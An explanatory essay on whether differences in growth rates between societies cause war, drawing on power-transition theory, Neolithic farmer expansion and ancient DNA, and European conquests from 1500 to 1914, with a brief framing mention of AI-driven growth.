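# Do Growth Gaps Between Societies Cause War? The Historical Record and What It Implies for AI

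## What a growth gap is and how it could lead to war

A growth gap is the difference between the rates at which two societies grow. If one country's output rises by 5 per cent a year and its neighbour's by 2 per cent, the growth gap is 3 percentage points. Writers have blamed wars on such gaps since antiquity. Their examples range from the first farmers, whose numbers rose faster than those of the foragers around them, to the European colonial empires and the rivalry of Britain and Germany before 1914. The question also matters for the future, because some economists think artificial intelligence could greatly speed up growth, perhaps in some places sooner than in others.

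Either side of a growth gap may find a reason to fight. Suppose a state is strong today but expects to be weak in twenty years. It can fight now at decent odds, or wait and live with whatever terms its rival offers then. If it attacks because it expects to be weaker later, it starts a preventive war. (A pre-emptive war responds to an attack that seems imminent.) The rising rival would often prefer to keep the peace by promising good behaviour, but nobody can hold it to that promise once it has grown. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Whether fighting makes sense for the declining state depends on how large its expected loss of strength is compared with the damage it would suffer in the war.

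The faster-growing side may also attack simply because it has become strong enough to take land, trade or tribute easily. This is an opportunistic war. But a state that will be even stronger next year can usually take the same prize more easily by waiting, so it needs a reason to hurry. A third party may be reaching for the same prize, or the state may expect its lead to shrink as its technology spreads.

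The same growth gap can therefore lead either side to attack. Anyone who accepts both explanations can account for any war afterwards, whichever side started it, so each explanation needs its own test.

### Size, growth and power

A size gap is a difference in how much two societies have now, in people or output. A large state and a small one that both grow at 2 per cent a year have a size gap but no growth gap, and the size gap may last for centuries without giving either a reason to act quickly. A power shift is a change over time in how likely each side would be to win a war between them. Growth gaps often cause power shifts, but each can occur without the other. The Soviet Union's first atomic test in 1949 shifted power in a day, independently of growth rates. *Accommodating Emerging Giants in the Global Economy*, a paper on trade and growth, treats Japan's rapid growth after the Second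 World War as a standard example of American relative decline. Yet decades of faster growth did very little to change Japan's chances in a war with the United States. The political scientist Jennifer Lind (2024), in *Back to Bipolarity*, judges that Japan has the economy of a great power but is unlikely to build the armed forces of one.

Growth rates matter because they compound. Suppose the larger state's output grows by 2 per cent a year, and the smaller state's by 2 per cent plus the gap:

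| Growth gap (percentage points) | Years to draw level from half the rival's size | Years to draw level from a tenth of the rival's size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | 236 |
| 3 | 24 | 79 |
| 10 | 7.4 | 25 |
| 30 | 2.7 | 9 |

The middle column is the logarithm of 2 divided by the logarithm of the ratio between the two growth factors (for the second row, 1.05 divided by 1.02). The rival's assumed growth rate of 2 per cent hardly matters, since the first figure falls only from 71 years to 70 if the rival does not grow at all. With a gap of 1 point, no leader now in office will see the overtaking. A gap of 3 points brings it within a generation, a period that general staffs do plan for. In its fastest decades, China grew at about 10 per cent a year, 7 or 8 points faster than the United States. At 30 points, the smaller state draws level in 2.7 years, less time than a navy needs to build an aircraft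 carrier, and after another 2.7 years it would be twice its rival's size.

Small growth gaps can also mislead the people living through them. A state with an output of 50 that grows at 3 per cent adds 1.5 in the first year, while a rival with an output of 100 that grows at 2 per cent adds 2. The smaller state is catching up in relative terms but falling further behind in absolute terms, so both governments can find figures to support whatever they already believe.

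A dangerous shift in power could come long before a rising state's economy matches the leader's. Lind compared each state that historians agree was a great power between 1820 and 1990 with the leading state of its day. The middle half had between 17 and 45 per cent of the leader's gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year), and the median was 27 per cent. The Soviet Union sustained the Cold War for decades, though its GDP peaked at about 44 per cent of America's. With a growth gap of 3 percentage points a year, a state that starts at a tenth of the leader's size reaches Lind's median in about 34 years and parity in about 79.

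### From output to armies

A country's military strength depends on several things besides its output, including the share of that output it spends on its forces. A state with an output of 50 that spends 6 per cent on its forces outspends a state with an output of 100 that spends 2 per cent. In wars since 1816, states that were richer than their opponents tended to spend a slightly smaller share on the military. Among states with similar income per head, twice the GDP relative to an opponent was associated with a share some 7 to 9 per cent smaller, so total spending would still be about 1.8 times as high.

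Economic growth does not immediately produce equal military strength, which depends on what a country has accumulated over years of spending. In *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, a set of reviews of a 2018 book by the political scientist Michael Beckley, Christopher Layne relays Beckley's point that the United States spent some five decades accumulating its weapons and the industry behind them. A challenger that matches American output this year would not yet have matched that stock. The lag gives the slower-growing side warning and time to act.

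The lag offers less protection when growth is faster. If arms purchases rise by 5 per cent a year and nothing wears out, the last three years account for about 14 per cent of everything a state has ever bought. If they rise by 32 per cent a year, the last three years account for more than half. A very fast grower can therefore make its rival's old stockpile nearly irrelevant in a few years, if it can train people to use the new equipment.

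A state's military potential depends partly on what it has left after meeting its people's basic needs. Anders, Markowitz and Fariss (2020), in *Bread Before Guns or Butter*, subtract the cost of subsistence from GDP and call the remainder surplus domestic product. If two states each produce 1,000, but subsistence costs 700 in the more populous one and 100 in the other, their surpluses are 300 and 900. If both then grow by 10 per cent with no change in population, the first state's surplus rises by a third, to 400, and the second's by 11 per cent, to 1,000. For a poor country, then, growth in GDP understates growth in military potential. Anders and colleagues found strong evidence that the distribution of power shapes states' decisions to arm when they measured power by surplus domestic product, but mixed evidence when they used GDP.

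The kind of growth that helps most in war has also changed. In ten European countries, the share of the population in the military rose for some 900 years, peaked in the early twentieth century and has fallen since. This is probably because poor societies need nearly everyone to farm. As farms became more productive, more men could join the army, and as incomes rose further, governments found it cheaper to replace soldiers with equipment. Faster population growth therefore gave agrarian societies a fairly direct military advantage, while the strength of industrial societies depends more on output per person and the machines it pays for.

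### Three measures of national power

Claims that one state is overtaking another rely on a measure, which often goes unstated. The usual one is total GDP, which is available for most countries over long periods and, in Lind's test, separated the great powers from the rest quite well. But it overrates poor, populous countries that use most of their output for subsistence. It also depends on how currencies are converted. Layne recounts that in 2014 the International Monetary Fund announced that China had passed the United States at purchasing power parity, which corrects for lower Chinese prices. At market exchange rates, China was still behind.

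Scholars of power transitions, when a faster-growing challenger overtakes a leading state, have more often used the Composite Index of National Capabilities (CINC). It averages a country's share of the world total on six items: population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy use, military spending and military personnel. These items suit the world of 1914 but leave out technology, skill and organisation, and the results since about 1970 are odd. Lind points out that on CINC the Soviet Union overtook the United States in the 1970s, just as it was falling behind technologically. CINC also puts China near parity with the United States in the 1980s and ranks India third in the world in 2007, far ahead of Germany, France and Britain.

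Beckley's objection applies to both. A big country must police, protect and provide for a big population, and he wants to count only what remains after those costs. Nobody has good figures for them over two centuries, so he multiplies GDP by GDP per head as a proxy. The effect on forecasts is large. With a growth gap of 3 points, a challenger with half the leader's GDP and four times its population would match the leader's GDP in 24 years. On Beckley's measure, it would start at a sixteenth of the leader's score and need 48 years to catch up if neither population changed.

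The shortcut has its own faults, because GDP per head is a poor guide to whether a government can concentrate resources on war. Lind notes that before the Second World War, Japan's GDP per head was at or below the bottom of the usual range for great powers, yet Japan built forces that could fight the leading state. By Lind's count, the typical great power had only 15 per cent of the leader's score on Beckley's measure, so a low score is weak evidence that a country can't challenge the leader. Emma Ashford, a reviewer in the roundtable, thinks Beckley is better at exposing the flaws of existing measures than at avoiding them. Steve Chan is more pessimistic in *So What About a Power Shift?*, arguing that scholars disagree about what power is and can't know what to measure until they settle that.

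That seems too strong for this purpose. When all three measures move the same way, we can be reasonably confident about the direction of a power shift, but much less so about when one society overtook another. Arguments that depend on whether a war began just before or just after that point therefore deserve suspicion.

### How large growth gaps have been

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson found that three modes of steady growth, which he calls hunting, farming and industry, describe estimates of world output over two million years well. His later IEEE Spectrum essay, *Economics Of The Singularity*, rounds the doubling times to about 250,000 years for hunting, 900 years for farming and 15 years for industry.

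These doubling times come to yearly growth of about 0.0003 per cent for foragers, 0.08 per cent for farmers and 4.7 per cent for industry. The gap between farmers and foragers was less than a tenth of a percentage point. A farming population half the size of its forager neighbours would have needed about nine centuries to draw level, too slow for anyone to notice in a lifetime. In one version of Hanson's model, the doubling time falls to 58 years around 1730 and to 15 years around 1903. Compared with a farming economy, those rates give gaps of roughly 1 and then nearly 5 points. A society growing that much faster could close a twofold difference in about 60 years, and later in about 15, which was fast enough for statesmen to see. These figures are for world output, so they are only a loose guide to the gap between any two neighbouring societies.

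The historical growth figures are also less reliable than they look. Hanson's series has 54 data points and relies on two population estimates for the period before 10,000 BC. The economic historian Brad DeLong derived most of the output figures from population figures by assuming that people lived near subsistence. Ben Garfinkel, in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), traced another widely used set of numbers, covering 10,000 BC to 400 BC, to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He considers most premodern growth data extremely unreliable.

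Paul Christiano, replying to Garfinkel, accepted much of this but also doubted the three modes, because they fit badly after 1500, where the data are best, and because he thinks smooth acceleration is a simpler explanation. In the discussion under Garfinkel's post, David Roodman conceded that growth may have come in bursts, since the world economy of 1820 was surprisingly large under his own smooth-acceleration model. Both sides agree that growth sped up enormously around the Industrial Revolution. Hanson goes further, extrapolating from three earlier jumps to a coming fourth mode in which output doubles every week or two. One of those three jumps is based on comparing the size of the human population with the size of animal brains.

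### Where the idea comes from and what would test it

The most famous statement of the idea comes from Thucydides, the Athenian historian of the war that began in 431 BC, who attributed the war to "the growth of Athenian power and the fear which this caused in Sparta". *Preventive war*, a chapter in the 1989 book *The Balance of Power*, sets that line beside one by the geographer Halford Mackinder, who traced the great wars of history to the "unequal growth of nations". A.F.K. Organski developed the idea into a theory in *World Politics* (1958). He argued that countries overtake one another because they industrialise at different times, and that the danger comes when a challenger that dislikes the existing order approaches the strength of the state that runs it. Robert Gilpin, in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), put more weight on the leader's problems. He argued that dominance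 grows more expensive while the leader's technology and methods spread to its rivals, until the old arrangements no longer match the distribution of strength, and that war has usually resolved the mismatch. The accounts differ on who attacks. Thucydides' sentence is about the fear of the slower-growing side, Organski expected the challenger to strike, and Gilpin allowed that a declining leader might strike first.

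Two countries almost never grow at the same rate, so a historian who begins with a list of wars will find a growth gap before nearly every one. A better test is whether war followed large gaps more often than small ones, counting the cases where no war occurred. The United States outgrew and overtook Britain in the late nineteenth century without a war between them. Japan's long run of faster growth after 1945 led to trade disputes with the United States but no fighting. China's has so far led to no fighting with the United States either.

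A single war can still provide evidence if the right details survive. If the war was preventive, the slower-growing side should have attacked first, and its leaders should have said in private that they expected their position to weaken. Such statements are better evidence if they were made before the leaders had decided on war and needed to justify it. If the war was opportunistic, the attacker should have held back while victory looked difficult and attacked once it looked easy. Cases in which leaders discussed a preventive attack and rejected it are evidence against the claim that growth gaps lead to preventive war.

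Conquests are also hard to attribute to differences in current growth rates. A society that had grown faster for centuries usually arrived with more people, better weapons and, in the Americas, diseases to which the inhabitants had no resistance. The size gap at contact may fully explain the attack, whatever the two growth rates were that year.

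## How farming populations spread at the expense of foragers

People in the Near East began growing crops more than 11,000 years ago. By about 4000 BC farming had reached Britain and Denmark, and over most of Europe the people who lived by hunting, fishing and gathering had disappeared or taken up farming themselves. Farmers may have driven the foragers out by force, or they may just have raised more children on the same land. Nobody left a written account, so the evidence comes from radiocarbon dates, skeletons and DNA.

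### A wave that needs no fighting

In 1971 the archaeologist Albert Ammerman and the geneticist Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza compared the ages of 53 early farming sites with their distances from the Near East. They found that farming had crossed Europe at about one kilometre a year. To explain the speed they borrowed a model from population biology, the wave of advance. It assumes that farmers multiply wherever land is free, and that grown children settle some distance from their parents in no particular direction. If *n* is the density of farmers at a place *x* and a time *t*, then

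∂n/∂t = rn(1 − n/K) + D ∂²n/∂x²

Here *r* is the yearly growth rate when land is plentiful, *K* is the highest density the land can feed, and *D* measures how quickly people spread out. At the leading edge farmers are so few that *n*/*K* is almost zero. Suppose the density there falls away with distance as e^(−s(x − vt)), where *v* is the speed of the front and *s* is how steeply the density falls. The equation then reduces to v = r/s + Ds. The smallest value this can take, at s = √(r/D), is the speed at which a population that starts in one limited area ends up travelling:

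v = 2√(rD)

The formula for the speed does not include *K*, so the speed depends on how fast a few families multiply at the frontier, not on how crowded the land behind them becomes.

Ammerman returned to the problem with a much larger sample of 735 sites. *Tracing the Origin and Spread of Agriculture in Europe* (Pinhasi, Fort and Ammerman, 2005) measured a speed of 0.6 to 1.3 kilometres a year. The model's inputs came from anthropological records: growth of 2.9 to 3.5 per cent a year, generations of 29 to 35 years, and an average squared move of 900 to 2,200 square kilometres per generation. Values near the middle are 3.2 per cent, 32 years and 1,500 square kilometres (a typical move of about 39 kilometres). *D* is the squared move divided by four times the generation, or 11.7 square kilometres a year, which gives a speed of 1.2 kilometres a year. That is too fast, because children stay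 with their parents until they grow up. Dividing by 1 + *rT*/2, where *r* is the growth rate and *T* is the length of a generation, accounts for this delay and lowers the speed to 0.8 kilometres a year. The full range of inputs gives 0.6 to 1.1 kilometres a year, close to the speed measured from the sites.

The agreement between the predicted and observed speeds is weaker evidence than it looks. The predicted speed depends on the square root of the growth rate, so very different growth rates give similar speeds. At 1 per cent growth, with the same movement, the front still advances by 0.6 kilometres a year. The model also treats the land as empty. Farmers who killed every forager they met would advance at the same speed as farmers who never met one, if they had as many children and moved as far. The speed shows that war wasn't necessary for the spread, but not whether it happened.

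Later models include the foragers. *A three-population wave-of-advance model for the European early Neolithic* (Aoki 2020) found that competition with surviving foragers slows the farmers' advance. Foragers could also take up farming, which speeds the advance. *Cultural Diffusion Was the Main Driving Mechanism of the Neolithic Transition* estimates that the movement of farmers accounts for about 60 per cent of the European spread and adoption by others for 40 per cent. In southern Africa, where the front moved at 1.4 to 3.3 kilometres a year, adoption accounted for most of the spread.

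### How fast did farmers multiply?

If farmers at the frontier grew by 3 per cent a year while nearby foragers barely grew, a farming settlement with a tenth of the foragers' numbers would match them in just under 80 years. In Hanson's world averages, by contrast, the gap between farming and foraging growth rates is less than a tenth of a percentage point.

Genetic evidence suggests that population growth did speed up with farming. In 2011 Christopher Gignoux, Brenna Henn and Joanna Mountain studied mitochondrial DNA, which children inherit only from their mothers. They separated the lineages typical of farmers from those typical of foragers and used the branching of each to estimate past population sizes. They estimated that populations grew about five times as fast after the invention of farming as in earlier forager expansions. In West Africa this growth began around 4,600 years ago, close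 to the archaeological date for farming there, while the southern African forager lineages showed no growth over 20,000 years.

In *Growing genetic data suggest a two-phase model for prehistoric population expansions*, the anthropologist John Hawks (2011) welcomed the African results but doubted the European ones. Many lineages now common in Europe arrived from elsewhere, so the population growth estimated from living people's DNA may have happened in western Asia.

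Zahid, Robinson and Kelly found in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record* (2016) that foragers in Wyoming and Colorado grew about as fast over the long run as European societies that were farming or taking it up. They used the number of dated samples from each period as a rough measure of its population, since more people leave more charcoal and bone behind. From 7,900 dates, they estimated that the foragers grew by 0.041 per cent a year between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, a rate at which a population doubles about every 1,700 years.

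Both findings can be true because a long-run average can include a short boom. A population that grew by 3.2 per cent a year for one century, and then not at all for the next 7,900 years, would have averaged 0.04 per cent. Zahid and colleagues found short-term swings more than ten times as large as the long-run rate. In Britain and Ireland, the number of dated samples rises by more than 1 per cent a year when cereal farming arrives, around 4000 to 3850 BC.

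The two methods also measure different populations. Radiocarbon dates reflect everyone in a region, so the total might hardly change if farmers doubled while foragers halved. Mitochondrial lineages track the descendants of particular groups wherever they went. The radiocarbon comparison is between American foragers and European farmers, who never competed for the same land, so it provides little evidence about the growth gap between neighbours.

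Skeletal evidence suggests why a population boom would have been brief. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture*, a review, cites cemetery evidence that births per woman in the Levant rose from 4.5 to 10. Cemeteries can't show how much deaths rose, however, and growth is extremely sensitive to the balance between births and deaths. Zahid and colleagues calculate that 4.11 births per woman would sustain growth of 0.04 per cent, and that 4.15 would double that rate. If births really rose by several per woman, deaths must have caught up before long, or the population would have kept growing rapidly for millennia.

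The first farmers did not have more children because their work was easier. In 2011 the economist Samuel Bowles compared the calories that foraging and early cereal farming yield per hour of labour, counting storage and processing, and concluded that the first farmers were no more productive than foragers. But farming fed more people per square kilometre, and Bowles suggested that it spread because it raised population and perhaps also because it helped communities fight. So the growth gap of this period was in population, and it probably lasted only while there was land to fill.

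### Population replacement in ancient DNA

The wave of advance model predicts that farmers' descendants make up most of the later population, as they did across most of Europe. Olalde, Altena and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Lasting Lower Rhine-Meuse forager ancestry shaped Bell Beaker expansion* that 70 to 100 per cent of ancestry was replaced between 6500 and 4000 BC.

Denmark has one of the most detailed records of this spread. *100 ancient genomes show repeated population turnovers in Neolithic Denmark* (Allentoft, Sikora and colleagues, 2024) reports the genomes of 100 people who lived over a span of 7,300 years. For some 4,500 years the foragers remained genetically uniform, even as their tools changed. Around 3900 BC, farmers of largely Anatolian descent arrived, and ancestry, diet and vegetation all changed at once. Only some of the later farmers had Danish forager ancestry, and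 it rarely exceeded a tenth of their ancestry. One man buried at Dragsholm had forager ancestors but ate a farmer's diet, so at least a few locals joined the newcomers.

Modellers disagree about why farming spread through Scandinavia at only 0.44 to 0.66 kilometres a year. *Estimating the relative importance of demic and cultural diffusion* attributes the low speed to slower population growth among Scandinavian farmers, whereas *Demic and cultural diffusion propagated the Neolithic transition* argues that speeds below about 0.68 kilometres a year require foragers to have taken up farming. The Danish genomes support the slower-growth explanation, at least for Denmark.

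About a thousand years later the Danish farmers were themselves replaced by people whose ancestors had herded animals on the steppe north of the Black Sea. A similar change followed in Britain from about 2450 BC, when newcomers from the Continent brought a style of pottery known as Beaker. Armit and Reich (2021), in *The return of the Beaker Folk?*, report that 93 per cent of Britain's gene pool changed. Olalde and colleagues trace the newcomers to the lower Rhine and Meuse and estimate that the earlier British farmers contributed at most 8 per cent of Early Bronze Age ancestry, and possibly none.

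Modest differences in growth can produce figures like these without extermination. Suppose newcomers make up a tenth of a population, marry only among themselves, and have an annual growth rate 1 percentage point higher than everyone else's. After about 440 years, they will make up nine-tenths of the population. With ancient DNA samples spread over several centuries, this gradual replacement is hard to distinguish from a massacre followed by resettlement.

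Archaeological evidence from Britain suggests there was no massacre. Armit and Reich find no mass graves or battle sites from the period and no rise in violent injuries. They also find that burnt cereal grains become scarce from about 3350 BC, and scarcer still from 2850 BC until the newcomers arrive, a sign that the earlier population had already shrunk. But most Late Neolithic Britons cremated their dead or disposed of them in ways that leave little trace, so most of the bodies that might show wounds are missing. For the same reason, local people could have survived for centuries after 2450 BC without appearing in the record.

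### Disease, marriage and mass graves

Plague could have emptied land before newcomers arrived. Allentoft and colleagues note that plague was widespread in Europe at the time of the second Danish replacement, and that forests had been growing back on abandoned land. They also cite evidence of violence in those centuries. In *Population discontinuity in the Paris Basin*, Seersholm, Ramsøe and colleagues (2026) sequenced DNA from 132 people buried in a tomb at Bury, 50 kilometres north of Paris. They found that two largely unrelated populations had used the tomb, one before about 3000 BC and one after. Forest regrew in the region between 2900 and 2500 BC, and they suggest that the newcomers may have expanded into empty land.

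Plague is only one possible cause of these collapses. Three of the 74 people tested from the earlier phase at Bury carried the bacterium, against 28 per cent at a Swedish tomb, and the infected were not concentrated in the last generations. A lethal epidemic might still have left few victims in a family tomb if survivors buried them elsewhere or nobody survived to bury them. The collapses can't explain why the foragers of 5500 BC gave way to farmers, because they came long after farming had spread and the people replaced were themselves farmers.

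Some foragers never met the farmers who succeeded them. In parts of the western Mediterranean, the last forager camps date from nearly 200 years before the first farming villages, according to *Potential interactions between Mesolithic hunter-gatherers and Neolithic farmers in the Western Mediterranean*. In other places the two groups lived side by side. At the Blätterhöhle, a cave near Hagen in Germany, people with a farming diet and people with a forager's diet used the same burial place. *2000 years of parallel societies in Stone Age Central Europe* (2013) presents this as evidence that foragers kept their way of life for about 2,000 years after farmers arrived.

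Olalde and colleagues found that people in the wetlands of the lower Rhine and Meuse still had about half their ancestry from foragers some 3,000 years after such a high share had disappeared from most of Europe. All 43 Early and Middle Neolithic men in the sample carried male lineages typical of foragers, yet 50 of 71 maternal lineages came from farmers. Women from farming villages had evidently joined forager communities, and they probably brought farming knowledge with them. DNA can't show whether they came through marriage or capture. The faster-growing farming population did not overwhelm its neighbours in this region, where the land suited fishing and hunting better than wheat.

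Mass graves show that there was violence. At Talheim, in south-west Germany, excavators found 34 men, women and children thrown into a pit around 5000 BC. Most had died from blows to the head, many from the stone adzes that farmers used. In 2015, Christian Meyer and colleagues described a grave of at least 26 people from about the same time at Schöneck-Kilianstädten, near Frankfurt. The attackers had broken the lower legs of many victims, and the near absence of young women suggests that they took some captive.

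The dead at both sites were farmers, and the weapons at Talheim suggest that the killers were farmers too. These communities shared crops, tools and ancestry, so we have no reason to suppose a large growth gap between attacker and victim. They lived near the end of the first farming culture of central Europe, when the best soils had been settled for centuries. Competition for land, perhaps after bad harvests, explains the graves better than an advance against foragers does. However, archaeologists have found very few skeletons of foragers who lived alongside the first farmers. If farmers did kill foragers in large numbers, the victims may lie in places nobody has excavated, or may never have been buried.

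In Denmark, the slower-growing side may have used force. Farming stopped short of the region for about a thousand years while foragers flourished on its coasts. Allentoft and colleagues suggest that these foragers may have been numerous and used to armed conflict, and so able to defend their territory. If so, they would have been resisting a growing neighbour, but there is no evidence that they struck first out of fear of how strong the farmers would become. Climate and poor conditions for crops could also explain the delay.

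### Children or weapons

If early farmers fought mainly once land ran short, they had to decide how to divide the harvest between raising children and war. Hernandez-Lagos and Le Fur (2026) model that choice in *Is Inequality Inevitable?* In each society, an elite collects the harvest and divides it among its own consumption, workers' pay, farm works such as canals, and arms. Workers spend a fixed fraction of their pay on raising children, so higher pay means faster population growth.

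In this model, while there is free land, a society gains territory by having more people to occupy it, and arms bring no benefit. Once the region is full, each society's share of the land equals its share of total military capability, which depends on both arms and the number of workers. The return on arms is then proportional to the share of land that rivals hold. With *N* identical societies that share is 1 − 1/N, so the return is nearly twice as high among ten societies as between two. Growth is then partly a response to rivalry, because an elite may pay its workers more in order to raise future soldiers.

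The order of events in the Near East roughly fits the model. Hernandez-Lagos and Le Fur cite findings of no large-scale killing or fortification in the southern Levant for thousands of years after farming began. To the north, the earliest defensive wall, at Tell Maghzalia, dates from about 6500 BC, and signs of war appear at Hacilar around 5600 BC, as farming spread into the remaining free land. But this timeline helped to inspire the model, so it isn't an independent test. The data they apply to the model are house sizes at 1,173 sites around the world, which measure inequality, not fighting.

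The model's main limitation for studying growth gaps is that its crowded stage is solved only for identical societies. None outgrows the others, and each keeps the same share of the land while spending resources on arms that cancel out. The elites in the model also look only one period ahead and never choose between war and peace. The model can therefore explain why societies start arming when land fills up, but it can't predict whether a society would attack a faster-growing rival before falling too far behind.

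The prehistoric record has much the same limits. It gives good evidence that a population could take over nearly a whole region by outgrowing its neighbours, with no war that archaeologists can detect. But there were no governments, so it gives no evidence of how a government judged its chances in a war. Forager bands under pressure could also move away, fish a different coast or marry into a farming village. States have borders that stop most settlers, and their strength now depends much more on output per person than on population. A longer history of farming does help to predict which countries later colonised others, but by then the colonisers had armies, ships and treasuries.

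## Conquest by faster-growing states, 1500 to 1914

Between 1492 and 1914 a handful of western European states took control of most of the world's land. By the end they were growing much faster than the societies they ruled, but the order of events makes it harder to attribute their conquests to faster growth. Spain conquered Mexico and Peru more than two centuries before the Industrial Revolution, and Britain had been industrialising for about a century before it took most of its African colonies.

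### When a growing state should hurry

A state that will be stronger next year is usually better off waiting to fight, especially against a peer, because a war between peers is expensive and either side could win.

A weak target is different because the conqueror is almost certain to win, so its decision depends on the cost. Suppose a territory would bring its conqueror 8 a year for ever, and taking it would cost 100 today but 5 per cent less each year as the conqueror's ships and weapons improve. With interest at 5 per cent, the territory is worth 160, so conquest today yields a profit of 60. Conquest next year would cost 95 and yield 65, which is worth 61.9 today. The state therefore does better to wait, and its profit in today's terms is highest if it waits about five years.

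Now suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each year that some other power takes the territory first. The expected profit from waiting a year drops to 58.8, so the state attacks at once. In this example, growth lowers the cost of conquest, and the risk of losing the territory to a rival determines when the state attacks. Growth also makes more territories worth conquering. A territory that would cost 200 to conquer isn't worth attacking today but will be in about five years.

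If European conquest was opportunistic in this sense, the conquerors should have started with weak and accessible places, left strong ones until they became easier to conquer, hurried when competitors appeared, and mostly avoided attacking each other. That pattern would not prove that growth caused the conquests, since a stagnant state with a long-standing lead in weapons would behave the same way.

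### Spain's conquests before fast growth

Before 1700, the richest parts of Europe and Asia grew at similar rates. *Innovation and the Great Divergence* (Broadberry and Zhai, 2025) compares estimates of GDP per head reconstructed from tax, farm and customs records. The Yangzi Delta, China's richest region, had about as many people as France in 1600, and its GDP per head stayed roughly level with that of Britain and the Netherlands until the start of the eighteenth century. Holland had one burst of growth, from the 1540s to the 1620s, when its output rose by 1.9 per cent a year, while China's rose by 0.35 per cent a year between the 1400s and the 1620s. Holland's output then shrank for forty years and barely grew for the rest of the period.

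In the eighteenth century, the answer depends on whether growth means total output or output per head. China's output grew by 0.4 per cent a year from the 1690s to the 1840s, while Holland's grew by 0.04 per cent from the 1720s to the 1800s. But China's population grew by 0.7 per cent a year, so its output per head fell. Anyone who measured power by total output would have thought China was pulling away from the Dutch.

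Historians still disagree about when north-western Europe began to grow steadily. Jack Goldstone argued in *Dating the Great Divergence* (2021) that no leading economy there had strong, sustained growth before 1750, and perhaps not before 1800, because short bursts gave way to long stagnation. Broadberry replied in *Historical national accounting and dating the Great Divergence* (2021) that Britain kept its income gains between bursts, so the trend was upward. The dispute matters less for the question of conquest, because both accounts put the start of steady growth long after Spain had built its American empire. Broadberry and Zhai also find that Spain had no lasting growth between 1300 and 1800, as its income gains and losses cancelled out.

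Nobody has usable growth figures for the Aztecs or the Incas, but the accounts of their defeat point to causes other than a growth gap. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with several hundred soldiers. According to the New York Journal of Books review of *Empires of the Weak*, by the political scientist Jason Sharman, Francisco Pizarro conquered the Incas with an army of only 170. The Spaniards had steel swords, horses and some guns, and their opponents had none of these. In June 1520, however, the Aztecs drove Cortés out of their capital, Tenochtitlan, and killed hundreds of his men. Smallpox reached the city that autumn and killed the new emperor. Cortés returned in 1521 and took the city with about 900 Europeans, some 75,000 local allies and 13 small warships, which he used to control the surrounding lake.

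Cortés's two attempts make it hard to believe that European weapons were enough, although they aren't a clean experiment because he came back with more of everything. Many of his allies came from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs, and fought for reasons of their own. Pizarro arrived in Peru at the end of a civil war over the succession, which probably began because an epidemic killed the previous emperor.

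The conquerors had a reason to hurry, but it had little to do with Spain's growth. Cortés had sailed against the orders of the governor of Cuba, who sent a larger force to arrest him. If he had gone home to wait for better odds, somebody else would have taken Mexico. Many early colonies began as private ventures, and their leaders were competing with other adventurers for a prize that only one could have.

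### Hoffman and Sharman on European arms

Steel, horses and resistance to smallpox can't explain how Europeans defeated Ottomans, Indians or Chinese, who also had them after thousands of years of dense farming societies across Eurasia. The economic historian Philip Hoffman attributes the Europeans' success to guns. Gunpowder came from China, and armies all over Eurasia used it well, but by the 1700s Europeans dominated the technology. *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?* (Hoffman, 2012) explains this dominance with a model of war as a tournament.

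Two rulers want a prize worth *P*, such as a province or a reputation. Each must first pay a fixed cost *b* to set up an army and the taxes to support it. Each then chooses an amount of military effort, *z*₁ or *z*₂, at a cost of *c*₁ or *c*₂ per unit. That cost includes political trouble, since a king who can tax easily has a low *c*. The first ruler wins with probability *z*₁/(*z*₁ + *z*₂). Both raise their effort until another unit would cost more than it adds to their expected winnings, and total effort comes to

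z₁ + z₂ = P/(c₁ + c₂)

If the second ruler has the higher costs, he finds it worthwhile to compete only when

P ≥ b(1 + c₂/c₁)²

In Hoffman's model, two rulers with equal costs will fight if the prize is worth at least four times the fixed cost. If one of them can raise resources at a third of the other's cost, the prize must be worth at least sixteen times the fixed cost, because otherwise the weaker ruler will give up without a fight. Hoffman also includes learning by doing, so the more effort rulers put into fighting, the more chances their gunners and shipwrights have to find improvements.

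Walter Scheidel points out in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2017), a review of Hoffman's later book, that war was common in most premodern societies. War alone therefore can't explain the difference. Hoffman's model requires frequent wars, heavy spending on them, gunpowder as the main weapon, and few obstacles to copying rivals' latest inventions. Western Europe met all of these conditions for centuries. China's emperors mostly fought mounted nomads, against whom early guns were of little use. Japan's rulers had no one left to fight after the country was unified around 1600. In Hoffman's account, the growth gap between Europe and the rest of Eurasia was in military skill, and it opened while incomes were still about level. It came from rivalry among states of similar strength, none of which could defeat the others.

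Sharman thinks Europeans had no such advantage before the nineteenth century. In *Myths of military revolution*, he argues that the expeditions Europeans sent to Asia, Africa and the Americas lacked the things historians credit for Europe's military lead, such as large drilled armies backed by strong states. The forces were tiny, and massed musketeers firing in volleys hardly ever appeared outside Europe. In his view, Europeans were good at finding local allies and deferring to powerful rulers.

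Much of the evidence from Asia and Africa supports Sharman. Times Higher Education's *Empires of the Weak*, another review of his book, stresses that European trading rights depended largely on the goodwill of local powers such as the Mughal and Chinese empires. HistoryNet recounts that local rulers in West Africa allowed European forts and charged them substantial rents and fees, and that expeditions inland seldom went well. Around 1650 the ruler of Oman drove the Portuguese out of Muscat. In 1662 the Zheng family, who ran a trading and fighting fleet off the Chinese coast, expelled the Dutch from Taiwan. *Beyond Guns, Germs, and Steel*, an article on Oman and the Zheng family, concludes that European technology gave an advantage that could be overcome.

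India is harder for Sharman to explain. The British East India Company won control of Bengal after the Battle of Plassey in 1757, before British industry had made much difference. Bribery, Indian bankers and the decline of the Mughal empire all helped, which fits his account. But by the 1790s the Company collected more revenue than any other power in India, and it used that money and the Royal Navy to defeat Mysore, whose rulers had tried to build their own navy. Once a European organisation had a tax base in Asia, its naval and financial methods gave it an advantage that local rulers struggled to match.

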